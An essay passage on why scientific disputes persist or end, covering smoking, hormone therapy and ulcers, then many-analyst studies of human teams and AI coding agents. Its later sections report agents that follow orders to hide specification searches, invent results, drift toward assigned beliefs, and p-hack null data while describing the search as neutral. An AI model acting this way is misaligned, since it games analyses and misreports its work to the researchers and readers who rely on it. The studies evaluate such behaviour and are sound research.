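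Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found in 1984 that telling students to be fair did little to reduce their bias in judging studies. The bias disappeared when students asked themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its result had been the opposite. Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang found a bias among economists that is harder to justify. They showed 2,425 economists a set of statements and varied at random whom they named as the source. Economists agreed less with the same statement when the named source was outside the mainstream. A famous name may be some evidence that a claim is right, but a specialist who can judge the argument should need it less.

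### Tests that opponents design together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and commit in advance to what each result would mean. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez did this in the 1980s, with Edwin Locke as mediator, after their experiments had produced conflicting results on whether people work harder for goals they helped to set. They traced most of the difference to their instructions. Latham had given people reasons for an assigned goal, while Erez had only told them the goal.

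A later collaboration settled much of a dispute about money and happiness. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising above an income of about $75,000, but Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and reported in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023) that happiness levels off at about $100,000 among the least happy fifth of people but keeps rising for most others.

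Other collaborations have changed fewer minds. Supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on predictions and tested them on 256 people. The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory.

Minimum wage researchers have mostly answered one another in separate papers. Opponents could instead agree on the comparison states, the weights and the measure of employment before the data from the next increase arrive. This would help to the extent that it led both sides to trust the design before they knew the result. If Ada had given the design a 95 percent chance of being reliable instead of 50, a long run of "no effect" reports would have lowered her confidence to 31 percent instead of 82.

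## Disputes that ended, and what ended them

Medical researchers once argued over whether smoking causes lung cancer, what causes stomach ulcers, and whether hormones taken after menopause protect the heart. Specialists now agree on smoking and ulcers, and on part of the hormone question.

### Smoking and lung cancer

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century and became common in the first half of the twentieth. In 1939 a German researcher, Müller, reported that only 3 of 86 men with the disease were nonsmokers. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950), a study of hospital patients, Doll and Hill cited Müller's figures and named the main rival explanation, air pollution from car exhaust, tarred roads and coal fires. By the late 1950s, cohort studies had shown that smokers died of lung cancer about nine or ten times as often as nonsmokers.

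Nobody could randomly assign teenagers to smoke for forty years, and the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had developed much of the theory of randomized experiments, thought it premature to conclude that smoking causes lung cancer. In *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy*, a pamphlet of reprinted letters and articles, Fisher (1959) suggested that certain genes might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer. He had some evidence that genes influence smoking. Among 51 pairs of identical male twins from Germany, 24 percent had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51 percent of 31 non-identical pairs. He also reanalyzed Doll and Hill's data and found that men who inhaled had about 10 percent fewer lung cancers than he would have expected from the men who did not.

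Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, answered the critics in 1959. Their best-known argument concerns how common a hidden cause would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a share p₀ of nonsmokers have the factor, smoking will appear to have a relative risk of

RR = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

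This is always less than p₁ ÷ p₀, however large k is. The table shows the result for a factor nine times as common in one group as in the other, and for one 1.5 times as common.

| The factor multiplies the risk by | 90 percent of smokers have it, 10 percent of nonsmokers | 30 percent of one group have it, 20 percent of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 4.79 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 8.27 | 1.48 |
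| Upper limit | 9 | 1.5 |

To explain a ninefold risk, the genes Fisher proposed would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. That would be impossible if more than one in nine nonsmokers had them, because the share among smokers would exceed 100 percent. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of nonsmokers, so the genes would have to be more than 60 times as common among them. Nobody could name such a factor. Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's coauthors, had compared the personalities of smokers and nonsmokers. The trait most strongly linked to smoking, very often feeling like smashing things, was only 2.6 times as common among smokers.

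The same argument rules out very little when the relative risk is 1.07, the 2010 estimate for saturated fat. To explain that risk, a hidden factor would need to be only slightly more than 1.07 times as common among people who eat a lot of saturated fat as among those who eat less, and many ordinary habits differ between the two groups by more than that.

Cornfield showed that the genes Fisher proposed would need an extraordinary link to smoking, not that they were impossible. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce, 2016) attributes the failure of the genetic explanation mainly to the rise in lung cancer over time. Genes do not become many times more common in a few decades, so something in the environment must have changed. Fisher replied that he had never meant genes to explain the rise, and that smoking could not explain it either, because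 lung cancer was increasing faster in men while smoking was increasing faster in women. But lung cancer takes decades to develop, and women had taken up cigarettes later than men; their lung cancer rates later rose too. Fisher's position also required two unknown causes, one for the difference between smokers and nonsmokers and another for the rise, when smoking alone could explain both.

Later data contradicted his point about inhaling. By 1964 almost every study with adequate data showed that risk increased with the amount smoked and with inhaling. Another critic, Joseph Berkson, had suggested that the cohorts had happened to recruit unusually healthy nonsmokers. If so, the difference between smokers and nonsmokers should have shrunk over time, but it grew.

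The most direct test of Fisher's idea came much too late to affect the dispute. Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues, in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, followed Nordic twins for a median of 28.5 years and compared identical twins in pairs where only one had ever smoked. Although both twins had the same genes, the hazard ratio for lung cancer was 5.4 (confidence interval 2.1 to 14.0) for the twin who had smoked relative to the one who had not.

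In 1964, 14 years after Doll and Hill's paper, a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General delivered an official verdict. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006), the committee's ten members came from a list of about 150 scientists who had taken no public position. Medical associations, government agencies and the tobacco industry's own institute could each strike any name from the list. That made the verdict hard to dismiss as one side's opinion. Fisher had died in 1962 without changing his mind. Vandenbroucke and colleagues recall that Cornfield had argued in 1959 that observations alone can settle a question once they have ruled out every explanation but one.

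### Hormones and the heart

For much of the 1980s and 1990s, many doctors believed that hormone therapy after menopause prevented heart disease. In the American Nurses' Health Study, which followed 70,533 postmenopausal women for up to 20 years, the relative risk of coronary disease among those taking hormones was 0.61 (interval 0.52 to 0.71). By Cornfield's argument, a hidden factor could explain this if it was somewhat more than 1.64 (1 ÷ 0.61) times as common among the women who did not take hormones. Poverty or lack of exercise could plausibly have been that much more common among them.

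A trial was feasible because both treatment and placebo were pills. The Women's Health Initiative assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Given the placebo group's rate of coronary disease, detecting a 39 percent reduction takes about 5,300 women per group, and the trial had more than 8,000. The investigators stopped it in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancer had increased among the women taking hormones. The hazard ratio for coronary disease was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63), so these women had done slightly worse than those taking the placebo. A second trial, of estrogen alone in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy, gave a hazard ratio of 0.91 (0.75 to 1.12).

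Part of the explanation is probably that hormone users were healthier to begin with, and another part is timing. Women usually start hormones for hot flashes around menopause, which comes at an average age of 51 in the United States, but the women in the trials were 63 on average. In 2007 the investigators pooled the two trials and grouped the women by time since menopause.

| Years since menopause | Hazard ratio for coronary disease (95 percent interval) |
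|---|---|
| Less than 10 | 0.76 (0.50 to 1.16) |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 (0.84 to 1.45) |
| 20 or more | 1.28 (1.03 to 1.58) |

A trend this strong would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. The investigators also looked for a trend by age but found none that was statistically significant.

In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study as if it were a trial, following each woman from the time she started hormones. The original analysis had relied on questionnaires two years apart, so a woman who started hormones and had a heart attack before the next one counted as a nonuser. The new hazard ratio was 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) overall, 0.84 for women who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for those who started later. The cohort and trial results had differed partly because the analyses estimated different quantities.

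This ended the case for giving hormones to older women to protect their hearts. It left open whether hormones protect women who start early, because the data on those women are too imprecise. If 1 percent of them would develop coronary disease within five years, a trial would need about 24,000 women per group to detect a 24 percent reduction, nearly as many as the diet trial that nobody ran would have needed.

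In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nonetheless asked manufacturers to remove cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label. The FDA argued that the trial participants had been older and less healthy than the women who typically start hormones for hot flashes. The labels of pills and patches still warn about heart disease and breast cancer elsewhere, and now also include advice to consider treatment for women under 60 or within ten years of menopause. According to *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, officials also said early treatment may reduce deaths and cardiovascular disease, but none of the studies they cited for removing the warnings was a large placebo-controlled trial.

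*Contemporary hormone therapy does not worsen cardiovascular risk* (Swain, 2026) reports that a long-term study presented in November 2026 found no added risk of heart attack, stroke, blood clots or death in women aged 45 to 59. That supports the new labels, which concern the treatment of symptoms. It does not support the old claim that the therapy protects the heart, because finding no added risk does not show a benefit.

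### Ulcers and a bacterium

Until the 1980s most doctors blamed ulcers on excess stomach acid, often brought on by stress. Drugs that reduce acid healed ulcers, but the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped treatment. In 1982 two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall, grew a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, from stomach biopsies. They found it in almost all their ulcer patients.

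Skeptics could reply that the bacteria might only settle in stomachs already damaged. To show that they could infect a healthy stomach, Marshall drank a culture of them in 1984 and developed inflammation, though not an ulcer. A stronger test was to kill the bacteria and see whether ulcers still returned. An Austrian trial published in 1993 enrolled 104 patients with recurring ulcers in the duodenum, just below the stomach. It gave them an acid-reducing drug plus either two antibiotics or placebos for 12 days. Within a year of healing, ulcers had returned in 8 percent of the antibiotic group and 86 percent of the placebo group. An American team had found rates of 12 and 95 percent the year before.

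For a difference that large, the formula for the size of a diet trial gives about three people per group. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, but a few dozen patients were enough, while a diet trial needs tens of thousands. An endoscope also shows within weeks whether an ulcer has healed, so skeptical doctors at any hospital could repeat the experiment within about a year. In 1994, 12 years after Warren and Marshall first grew the bacterium, an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients.

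The acid theory was partly right, since acid contributes to ulcers and reducing it helps them heal. Painkillers such as aspirin also cause many ulcers in people without an infection.

### What the diet and wage questions lack

Each of these disputes ended with the help of a large effect, a decisive test that researchers could carry out, or a new measurement that distinguished between the rival explanations. The table shows whether the diet and wage questions meet the same conditions.

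| | Large effect | Feasible decisive test | Measurement that separates the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Yes, about ninefold | No | Yes, trends over time and effects of inhaling |
| Hormones | The claimed benefit was large | Yes, a placebo trial | Partly, time since menopause |
| Ulcers | Yes, 86 against 8 percent | Yes, a one-year trial | Yes, biopsies and cultures |
| Saturated fat | No, probably about 7 percent in five years | No | Partly, LDL and gene variants |
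| Minimum wages | No, for moderate increases | No | Partly, payroll records and job counts by wage |

One part of the dispute over saturated fat was whether LDL causes heart disease. Gene variants that lower LDL made the link between the two hard to explain by confounding, as the rise in lung cancer had done for the link between smoking and that disease. Few specialists now doubt that LDL causes heart disease, but the variants cannot show whether replacing butter with oil affects the heart in some other way.

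Official payroll records and job counts by wage level also narrowed the dispute over the minimum wage, but neither can measure how many jobs a state would have had without the law. A minimum wage of $60 an hour would probably have an effect too large to dispute, but no legislature is likely to pass one.

### Are these cases picked with hindsight?

Features shared by a few disputes that ended may not explain why they ended, since other disputes may have had the same features and stayed open. A fairer comparison takes one suspected cause and covers every disease it might be responsible for, including those on which experts hesitated. Smoking allows this comparison because researchers recorded many causes of death in the same cohorts. The cancer figures below come from Parascandola and colleagues, and those for coronary disease come from Poole's *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*.

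| Disease | Smokers' death rate divided by nonsmokers' | When a Surgeon General's report called smoking a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 10.8 | 1964 |
| Cancer of the larynx | 5.4 | 1964 |
| Cancer of the esophagus | 3.4 | 1982 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.9 | Not yet in 1982 |
| Coronary disease | 1.7 | 1979 |

Smoking causes all five diseases, but the experts took much longer to accept this where the effect was relatively small. A question can therefore stay open for decades even when the answer is yes. Coronary disease was an exception to the pattern, accepted before two cancers with higher ratios, perhaps because it is so common that far more data were available. The committees also counted the strength of an association as a reason to call it causal, so some of the pattern follows from their own rules.

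Poole argues that the delay over coronary disease was partly avoidable. A hidden factor that explains a difference in risk must also differ between the groups by more percentage points than the risk does. In Lilienfeld's study, about 2.0 percent of smokers and 0.8 percent of nonsmokers had a bad temper, a gap of 1.2 points. In one American cohort, smokers' risk of dying of coronary disease was 1.3 points higher than nonsmokers', so bad temper could not explain the difference, although the risk ratio of 1.7 had left that possibility open. This test rules out few hidden factors for saturated fat. If 5 percent of people who eat little of it develop coronary disease, a relative risk of 1.07 is a difference of only 0.35 points.

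The hindsight objection is partly right, because a dispute can look finished to the people involved when it is not. Many doctors thought the acid theory of ulcers was settled before 1982, and many prescribed hormones to protect the heart before 2002. Most labor economists in the 1996 survey likewise agreed that minimum wages raise unemployment, but they had no decisive experiment and no undisputed estimate of a large effect.

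## Same data, different answers: human teams and AI analysts

Two of the teams that studied California's fast-food wage used the same public datasets, but their estimates of the job loss ranged from 0.3 to 3.5 percent. They had chosen different comparison states, periods and adjustments. To measure how much such choices matter, the organizers of a many-analyst study give separate teams the same data and question, then compare their answers.

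### Human teams

In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). Such a count can exaggerate the disagreement, but the estimates also differed widely. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, which range from slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin to almost three times the odds.

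In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues published a study in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for government welfare programs. The teams disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The organizers looked for features of the teams and their analyses that could explain the differences, but 95.2 percent of the variation remained unexplained.

In a larger finance study published in 2024, Albert Menkveld and colleagues gave 164 teams the records of 720 million trades in futures on a European stock index. The teams tested six hypotheses, such as that the market's efficiency had not changed over time (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026, *AI “Errors”*). *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) puts the effort at 343 researchers and the equivalent of 27 years of work. The spread of the teams' estimates was comparable to the ordinary statistical uncertainty of a single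 estimate.

Menkveld's team called this spread the nonstandard error. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary across samples analyzed the same way, while a nonstandard error measures how much it varies across researchers analyzing the same sample. A larger sample reduces the standard error but may not reduce the nonstandard error, because the teams would still make different choices. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for the nonstandard error or for bias.

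### Political views and estimates

George Borjas and Breznau later compared the immigration estimates with the teams' own views on immigration policy. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) summarizes the result for 42 teams. Those that favored immigration tended to find that it increases support for welfare, and those that opposed it tended to find the reverse. For each additional percentage point of immigrants in the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in welfare support differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points.

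That number is hard to take literally. If the share of immigrants rose by ten points, the two groups would disagree by 28 points about what happened to public opinion. A few extreme estimates may have widened the gap between the averages, since one analysis from an anti-immigration team put the effect at −0.35. Measured in standard errors, the gap was only 0.6.

The teams already held their views, so the comparison shows only a correlation, and teams with different politics may also have differed in training or field. Bertran and colleagues note that in both the soccer and the immigration study, the teams' prior belief in the hypothesis was only weakly related to their results. Both findings can be correct, because preferring a policy is different from predicting what the data will show.

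### Were the teams answering the same question?

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from teams estimating different things. If players with dark skin got red cards in 0.4 percent of games and players with light skin in 0.3 percent, one team could report an odds ratio of 1.33 and another a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Both would be right, but the effect would seem large in the first report and tiny in the second. In the immigration data, a team could measure immigration as immigrants' share of a country's population or as the number arriving each year, and those two can have different effects.

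Some teams may also have made weak choices. Huang and colleagues caution that some of the human decisions in the finance study are debatable and arguably biased the results. If so, careful teams disagree less than the spread among all 164 teams suggests.

To test these objections, organizers would have to fix the estimand in advance, screen out poor analyses and repeat the exercise many times. This costs much less with AI analysts than with people, and several research groups tried it with AI in 2026.

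### AI analysts also disagree

Even the same model can give different answers to the same request. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models the routine task of measuring how often government appointees in the Canadian province of New Brunswick were reappointed and fitting a regression. They ran each combination of model, prompt and settings ten times, for 480 runs in total. The estimated slopes could differ in size and even in sign within a single combination. The differences came mostly from data preparation, such as how the code sorted records or handled missing values. Most runs still found no significant relationship, but a few would have led a reader to the opposite conclusion. The models wrote their code without seeing any results, so agents that can check and revise their work might be more consistent.

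Gao and Xiao imitated the finance study with 150 agents, 100 running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent received ten years of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, about seven billion rows, and tested six hypotheses. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

For a hypothesis about trading volume, nearly all the disagreement came from agents measuring different quantities. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares typically found a decline of 4.6 percent. Both can be right if investors traded fewer shares at higher prices. Among agents that used the same measure, the middle half of estimates spanned at most 0.25 points.

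Testing another hypothesis involved a choice that is easier to criticize. Some agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how well one price change predicts the next. In an efficient market it should be close to zero. A change from −0.2 to −0.1 is therefore an improvement, but it raises the signed value and lowers the absolute value. Agents that used the absolute value found a median trend of +1.6 percent a year, and those that kept the sign found −0.6 percent. The absolute value is arguably the better measure of distance from efficiency, so an expert might discard the other results.

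For a third hypothesis, about a measure of trading costs, no single choice explained more than 14 percent of the variation. Differences in what analysts estimate therefore account for almost all of some nonstandard errors but only a small part of others.

### Less disagreement than among people

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 repeat the original finance study. The model received a description of the data and wrote the code, which the researchers ran because the trading records were confidential. The model's estimates generally varied less than the human teams' and, on the hypotheses that required more judgment, also centered on different values from theirs. The model mostly fitted a straight-line trend, almost never worked with daily figures and rarely removed unusual observations, while the human teams were divided on all these choices.

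A narrow spread in these results mostly reflects a model's tendency to choose the same methods, not the precision of its estimates. Gao and Xiao found that 87 percent of the Sonnet agents measured efficiency by autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. A researcher who had used only Opus would have seen no disagreement about the measure. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex models, 34 of them counted volume in shares, though nobody had found a reason to prefer shares to dollars, and the middle half of the volume estimates spanned only 1.7 points.

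Huang and colleagues call the differences between the model and the human teams "AI errors", but they take no position on which is right. If the human teams made debatable choices, a model that avoids them may be closer to the truth.

### Agreement through copying

After the first round, Gao and Xiao tried to bring their 150 agents' estimates closer together. They first gave each agent written reviews of its report from other AI agents and let it revise its work. Forty-two percent of the agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Across all six hypotheses, 28 percent of the estimates moved toward the median and 36 percent moved away.

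Each agent then saw the five top-rated reports. The spread fell by 80 to 99 percent within the measures on which agents converged. Seventy-one percent of the agents that had measured efficiency by autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio used in the top-rated reports.

Of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars, 87 percent switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. They were probably not learning from good examples, as human researchers also do, because a good argument for one measure should have moved most agents in the same direction. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the switches and concluded that the agents were imitating the reports.

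Agreement that comes from copying adds almost no evidence. Suppose each analyst has a 60 percent chance of picking the better of two measures, and nobody knows beforehand which is better. If ten analysts work independently and all pick the same measure, the odds that it is the better one are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. If one analyst picked it and the other nine copied, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

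Ten runs of the same model are somewhere between these two cases, even if the agents never see one another's work, because they share tendencies that the model acquired in training. All 150 agents estimated trends with the same type of regression. None calculated relative changes, the method used by 58 percent of the teams in the human study. The instructions may have encouraged regression by asking for an average change per year. In any case, the agents' agreement is weak evidence about which method is better.

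### Telling an AI analyst what to find

Bertran and colleagues studied whether instructions can change an AI analyst's conclusions. They used the soccer data, a randomized trial of whether AI help changes how long programmers take, and American election surveys on television news and political views. For each dataset they fixed the quantity to be estimated, which partly addresses the objection that analysts estimate different things. They tested two models from Anthropic and two from the Chinese Qwen family, with five versions of the instructions and 4,946 runs in total.

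One version of the prompt was neutral. A second told the agent that it personally suspected the hypothesis was false, and a third that it was already convinced the hypothesis was true. The fourth told it to search exhaustively for the specification most favorable to the hypothesis. The fifth added that the agent must maximize the evidence, "I DONT CARE HOW", and must not mention this in its report.

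From the skeptical version to the most forceful one, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points for the election surveys and by 66 points for the programming trial. Most of the increase came from the orders to search. The skeptical and convinced agents differed only modestly, so the increase reflects the agents' compliance with an extreme request more than the effect of an attitude.

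A separate AI auditor read the record of every run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. It rejected 57 percent of the runs with the most forceful instructions and 23 percent of those with neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the differences in conclusions but did not remove them. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts, and it rejected that model's runs least often. Sonnet may have done better analyses, or the auditor may have been too lenient on work in its own style.

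Estimates for the election surveys ranged from negative to positive even among runs that passed the audit and had the same estimand. The spread was much smaller when agents received more guidance. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them deviate from it where they saw a reason, the estimates clustered around that team's original result.

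### Giving an AI analyst only a belief

Miao and colleagues used a gentler instruction. Their agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each read a short paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Twenty agents held each belief. All were told, in the same words, to analyze the data rigorously, and none were told to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 for its report.

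On the immigration question, the average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, which is 72 percent of the gap among the human teams. Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed about whether coffee is healthy, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether a certain balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Unlike the human teams, the agents received their beliefs from the researchers, so the beliefs caused the difference between the agents' answers.

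Miao and colleagues then scrambled the data so that immigration was no longer related to attitudes. The agents' results still differed in the direction of their beliefs, with a gap of 0.008. Since the scrambled data contained no real effect, this gap came entirely from the agents' choices.

In the first recorded round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results on all four questions. The gap between their results then grew from round to round, because each agent looked at its results before deciding what to try next. When a simple regression produced a negative effect of immigration, an anti-immigration agent accepted it as a consistent finding. A pro-immigration agent saw much the same number, suspected confounding between countries and planned more controls. Both reactions are reasonable, but each agent was more critical of the result it did not expect, like the students who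 judged studies of the death penalty.

The agents' beliefs also influenced what they measured. Specifications that used the share of immigrants in the population mostly gave negative effects, while those that used yearly arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds of using arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

The final choice widened the gap again, because agents tended to report a specification whose estimate was closer to their belief than their last-round average was. Suppose, in a hypothetical minimum-wage study, that two agents both begin with own-wage elasticities (OWEs) that average −0.10. By the tenth round, the estimates average −0.25 for the agent that expects job losses and −0.05 for the other. They finally report −0.40 and +0.05. Exploration accounts for 0.20 of the 0.45 gap, and selection for the other 0.25.

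### Why reviewers did not object

An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports, or 86 percent, finding no major methodological error in them. Miao and colleagues also had three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields assess each of 40 analyses. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of these analyses, or 78 percent. The AI reviewer passed reports from both sides of each question at similar rates.

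These figures do not prove that the analyses were sound, because the reviewers read summaries about as detailed as a typical paper's methods section and agreed with one another only weakly. Even a perfect reviewer would have missed the selection, because the summary of one specification does not reveal the 99 others. With real data and no agreed answer, such a reviewer can judge both reports competent and still not know which to believe.

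Before AI, the work of running each analysis limited this kind of search. Each of these agents took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so the 40 agents on the immigration question cost about $67. Someone who wants a respectable analysis with a particular conclusion can now afford to run many and keep one that reaches it.

### Newer models ignored the beliefs

The result about beliefs may already be out of date. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, repeated the immigration experiment with the same instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got nearly the same result as Miao and colleagues. Thirteen of the 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant effect in the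 direction of its belief.

They also found that the data file Miao and colleagues had shared assigned some respondents to the wrong country. This error probably does not explain the original result, because Sonnet 4.6 behaved much the same with the faulty file and a corrected one.

In a second experiment, a researcher working with groups that favor more open immigration asked GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding for a policy meeting. The agent reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed, which was not what the client would have hoped for. The agent had tried six measures of support for welfare and chose this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In repeated runs, 13 of 20 agents led with the same analysis, as did 11 of 20 when the client opposed immigration.

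The client's politics thus made little difference, but the strength of the result did. A coding agent keeps no memory between runs, so researchers can restart it with slightly different data and check whether it makes the same choice. Gunsilius and colleagues did this with random subsets of the countries. The agent chose its original analysis in 79 of 500 runs when that analysis gave a result at least as strong as before, and in 32 of 500 when the result was weaker. In its notes, the agent had described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

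The table lists the models behind each finding and what is known about newer ones.

| Finding | Models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs give different estimates (Cui and Alexander) | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Pro 3 | Still true of GPT-6-Luna |
| Estimates vary less than among human teams (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 | Not tested in these studies |
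| Agents copy top-rated reports (Gao and Xiao) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Not tested in these studies |
| Orders to find support change conclusions (Bertran and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Qwen3 Coder 480B | Not tested with the same orders |
| A stated belief changes estimates (Miao and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a check on GPT-5.4 | Absent in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna |

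James Zou, one of the three researchers behind the experiment on beliefs, has since found with Owen Queen that most published findings about language models disappear or weaken within 15 months.

### Significant findings in data without effects

Gunsilius and colleagues also tested newer models on data where they knew the right answer. They simulated 100 trials of an imaginary program that helps people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers randomly chose which participants entered the program, which had no effect on any outcome. They told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" for its next study, encouraged it to explore the data, and asked it to discuss the exploratory nature of the result.

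A result usually counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when there is no effect, is 5 percent or less. An analysis chosen in advance would therefore have been significant in about 5 of the 100 trials, but the agents reported significant findings far more often.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant finding | Tests the agent said it had run (median) | Significant findings whose opening said they fail, for example as consistent with chance |
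|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 1% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 54% |

Running many tests explains rates this high. If an agent runs k independent tests on data without effects, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. This is 54 percent for 15 tests and 98 percent for 76. The agents ran more tests than that, but their tests were correlated, since people who earn more also tend to work more hours. The agents also did not always pick the most significant result.

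The percentages in the second column overstate how often a careful reader would be misled, because many reports began by withdrawing their own finding. Without those reports, the share that led with a significant finding falls to about a quarter for the two Claude models, but only to 72 percent for GPT-6.1-Sol, and it hardly changes for GPT-6-Luna. A reader who copies just the headline number into a slide would still leave out the withdrawal.

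The instructions also asked for something compelling, and a human consultant might have responded the same way. The experiment had no human comparison group. The results do not show that an agent given a neutral question would search for significance in this way.

The high rates also appeared with data from real studies. Gunsilius and colleagues took data from three published studies and either shuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that never happened. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 percent of 102 such datasets. The analyses were also technically correct. When the researchers took programs that GPT-6-Luna had written in a related experiment and ran them on new data without effects, only 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the results were significant, about as many as chance should produce. The agent had used a valid test but had chosen it after seeing which result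 looked good.

### Card and Krueger's restaurants

Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents the data from Card and Krueger's 1992 survey of 410 fast-food restaurants. They asked for a difference-in-differences analysis and for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses an agent could justify. GPT-6-Luna reported that New Jersey's minimum wage increase had added 2.97 jobs per restaurant (p = 0.025), close to the original estimate of 2.75.

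The researchers then restarted the agent about 3,000 times, each time with 150 of the restaurants chosen at random, and repeated this with three other models. An agent that ignored the results when choosing its analysis would have about the same percentage in both columns of the table.

| Agent | Chose its original analysis when that gave at least as strong a result | Chose it when the result was weaker |
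|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 23.4% | 12.7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.2% | 90.4% |

The choices that mattered most for GPT-6-Luna were how to measure employment and whether to adjust for differences between restaurant chains. An agent could, for example, count all workers equally, or leave out managers and convert part-time jobs to full-time equivalents. The agents picked each option at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not. Two AI reviewers together judged 99.5 percent of these analyses sound. The preference for significance was much weaker than in the simulated trials, perhaps because the question and the method left the agents fewer choices.

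In 97 percent of its runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the request for the most compelling finding. One of its reports said that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence." Memory of the study may have helped, since Sonnet named Card and Krueger in 19 percent of the runs, so the researchers disguised the data by changing names, scales and years. Sonnet still chose its original analysis equally often whether the result was stronger or weaker, although it recognized the study in 11 percent of the disguised runs. In the simulated trials, the same model led with a significant finding 74 percent of the time, so its restraint depends on the task.

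Sonnet's analysis of the full data also gave a significant result (p = 0.041). Sonnet's consistency rules out the search for a striking result as a source of error, but every agent relied on the same telephone survey and the same assumption of parallel trends. If that assumption is wrong, all the agents' estimates are biased.

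## What can be verified in an AI's analysis, and what cannot

When an AI system writes a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Mathematicians who trust the kernel therefore do not have to trust the AI. They still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, but this usually takes much less work than checking the proof.

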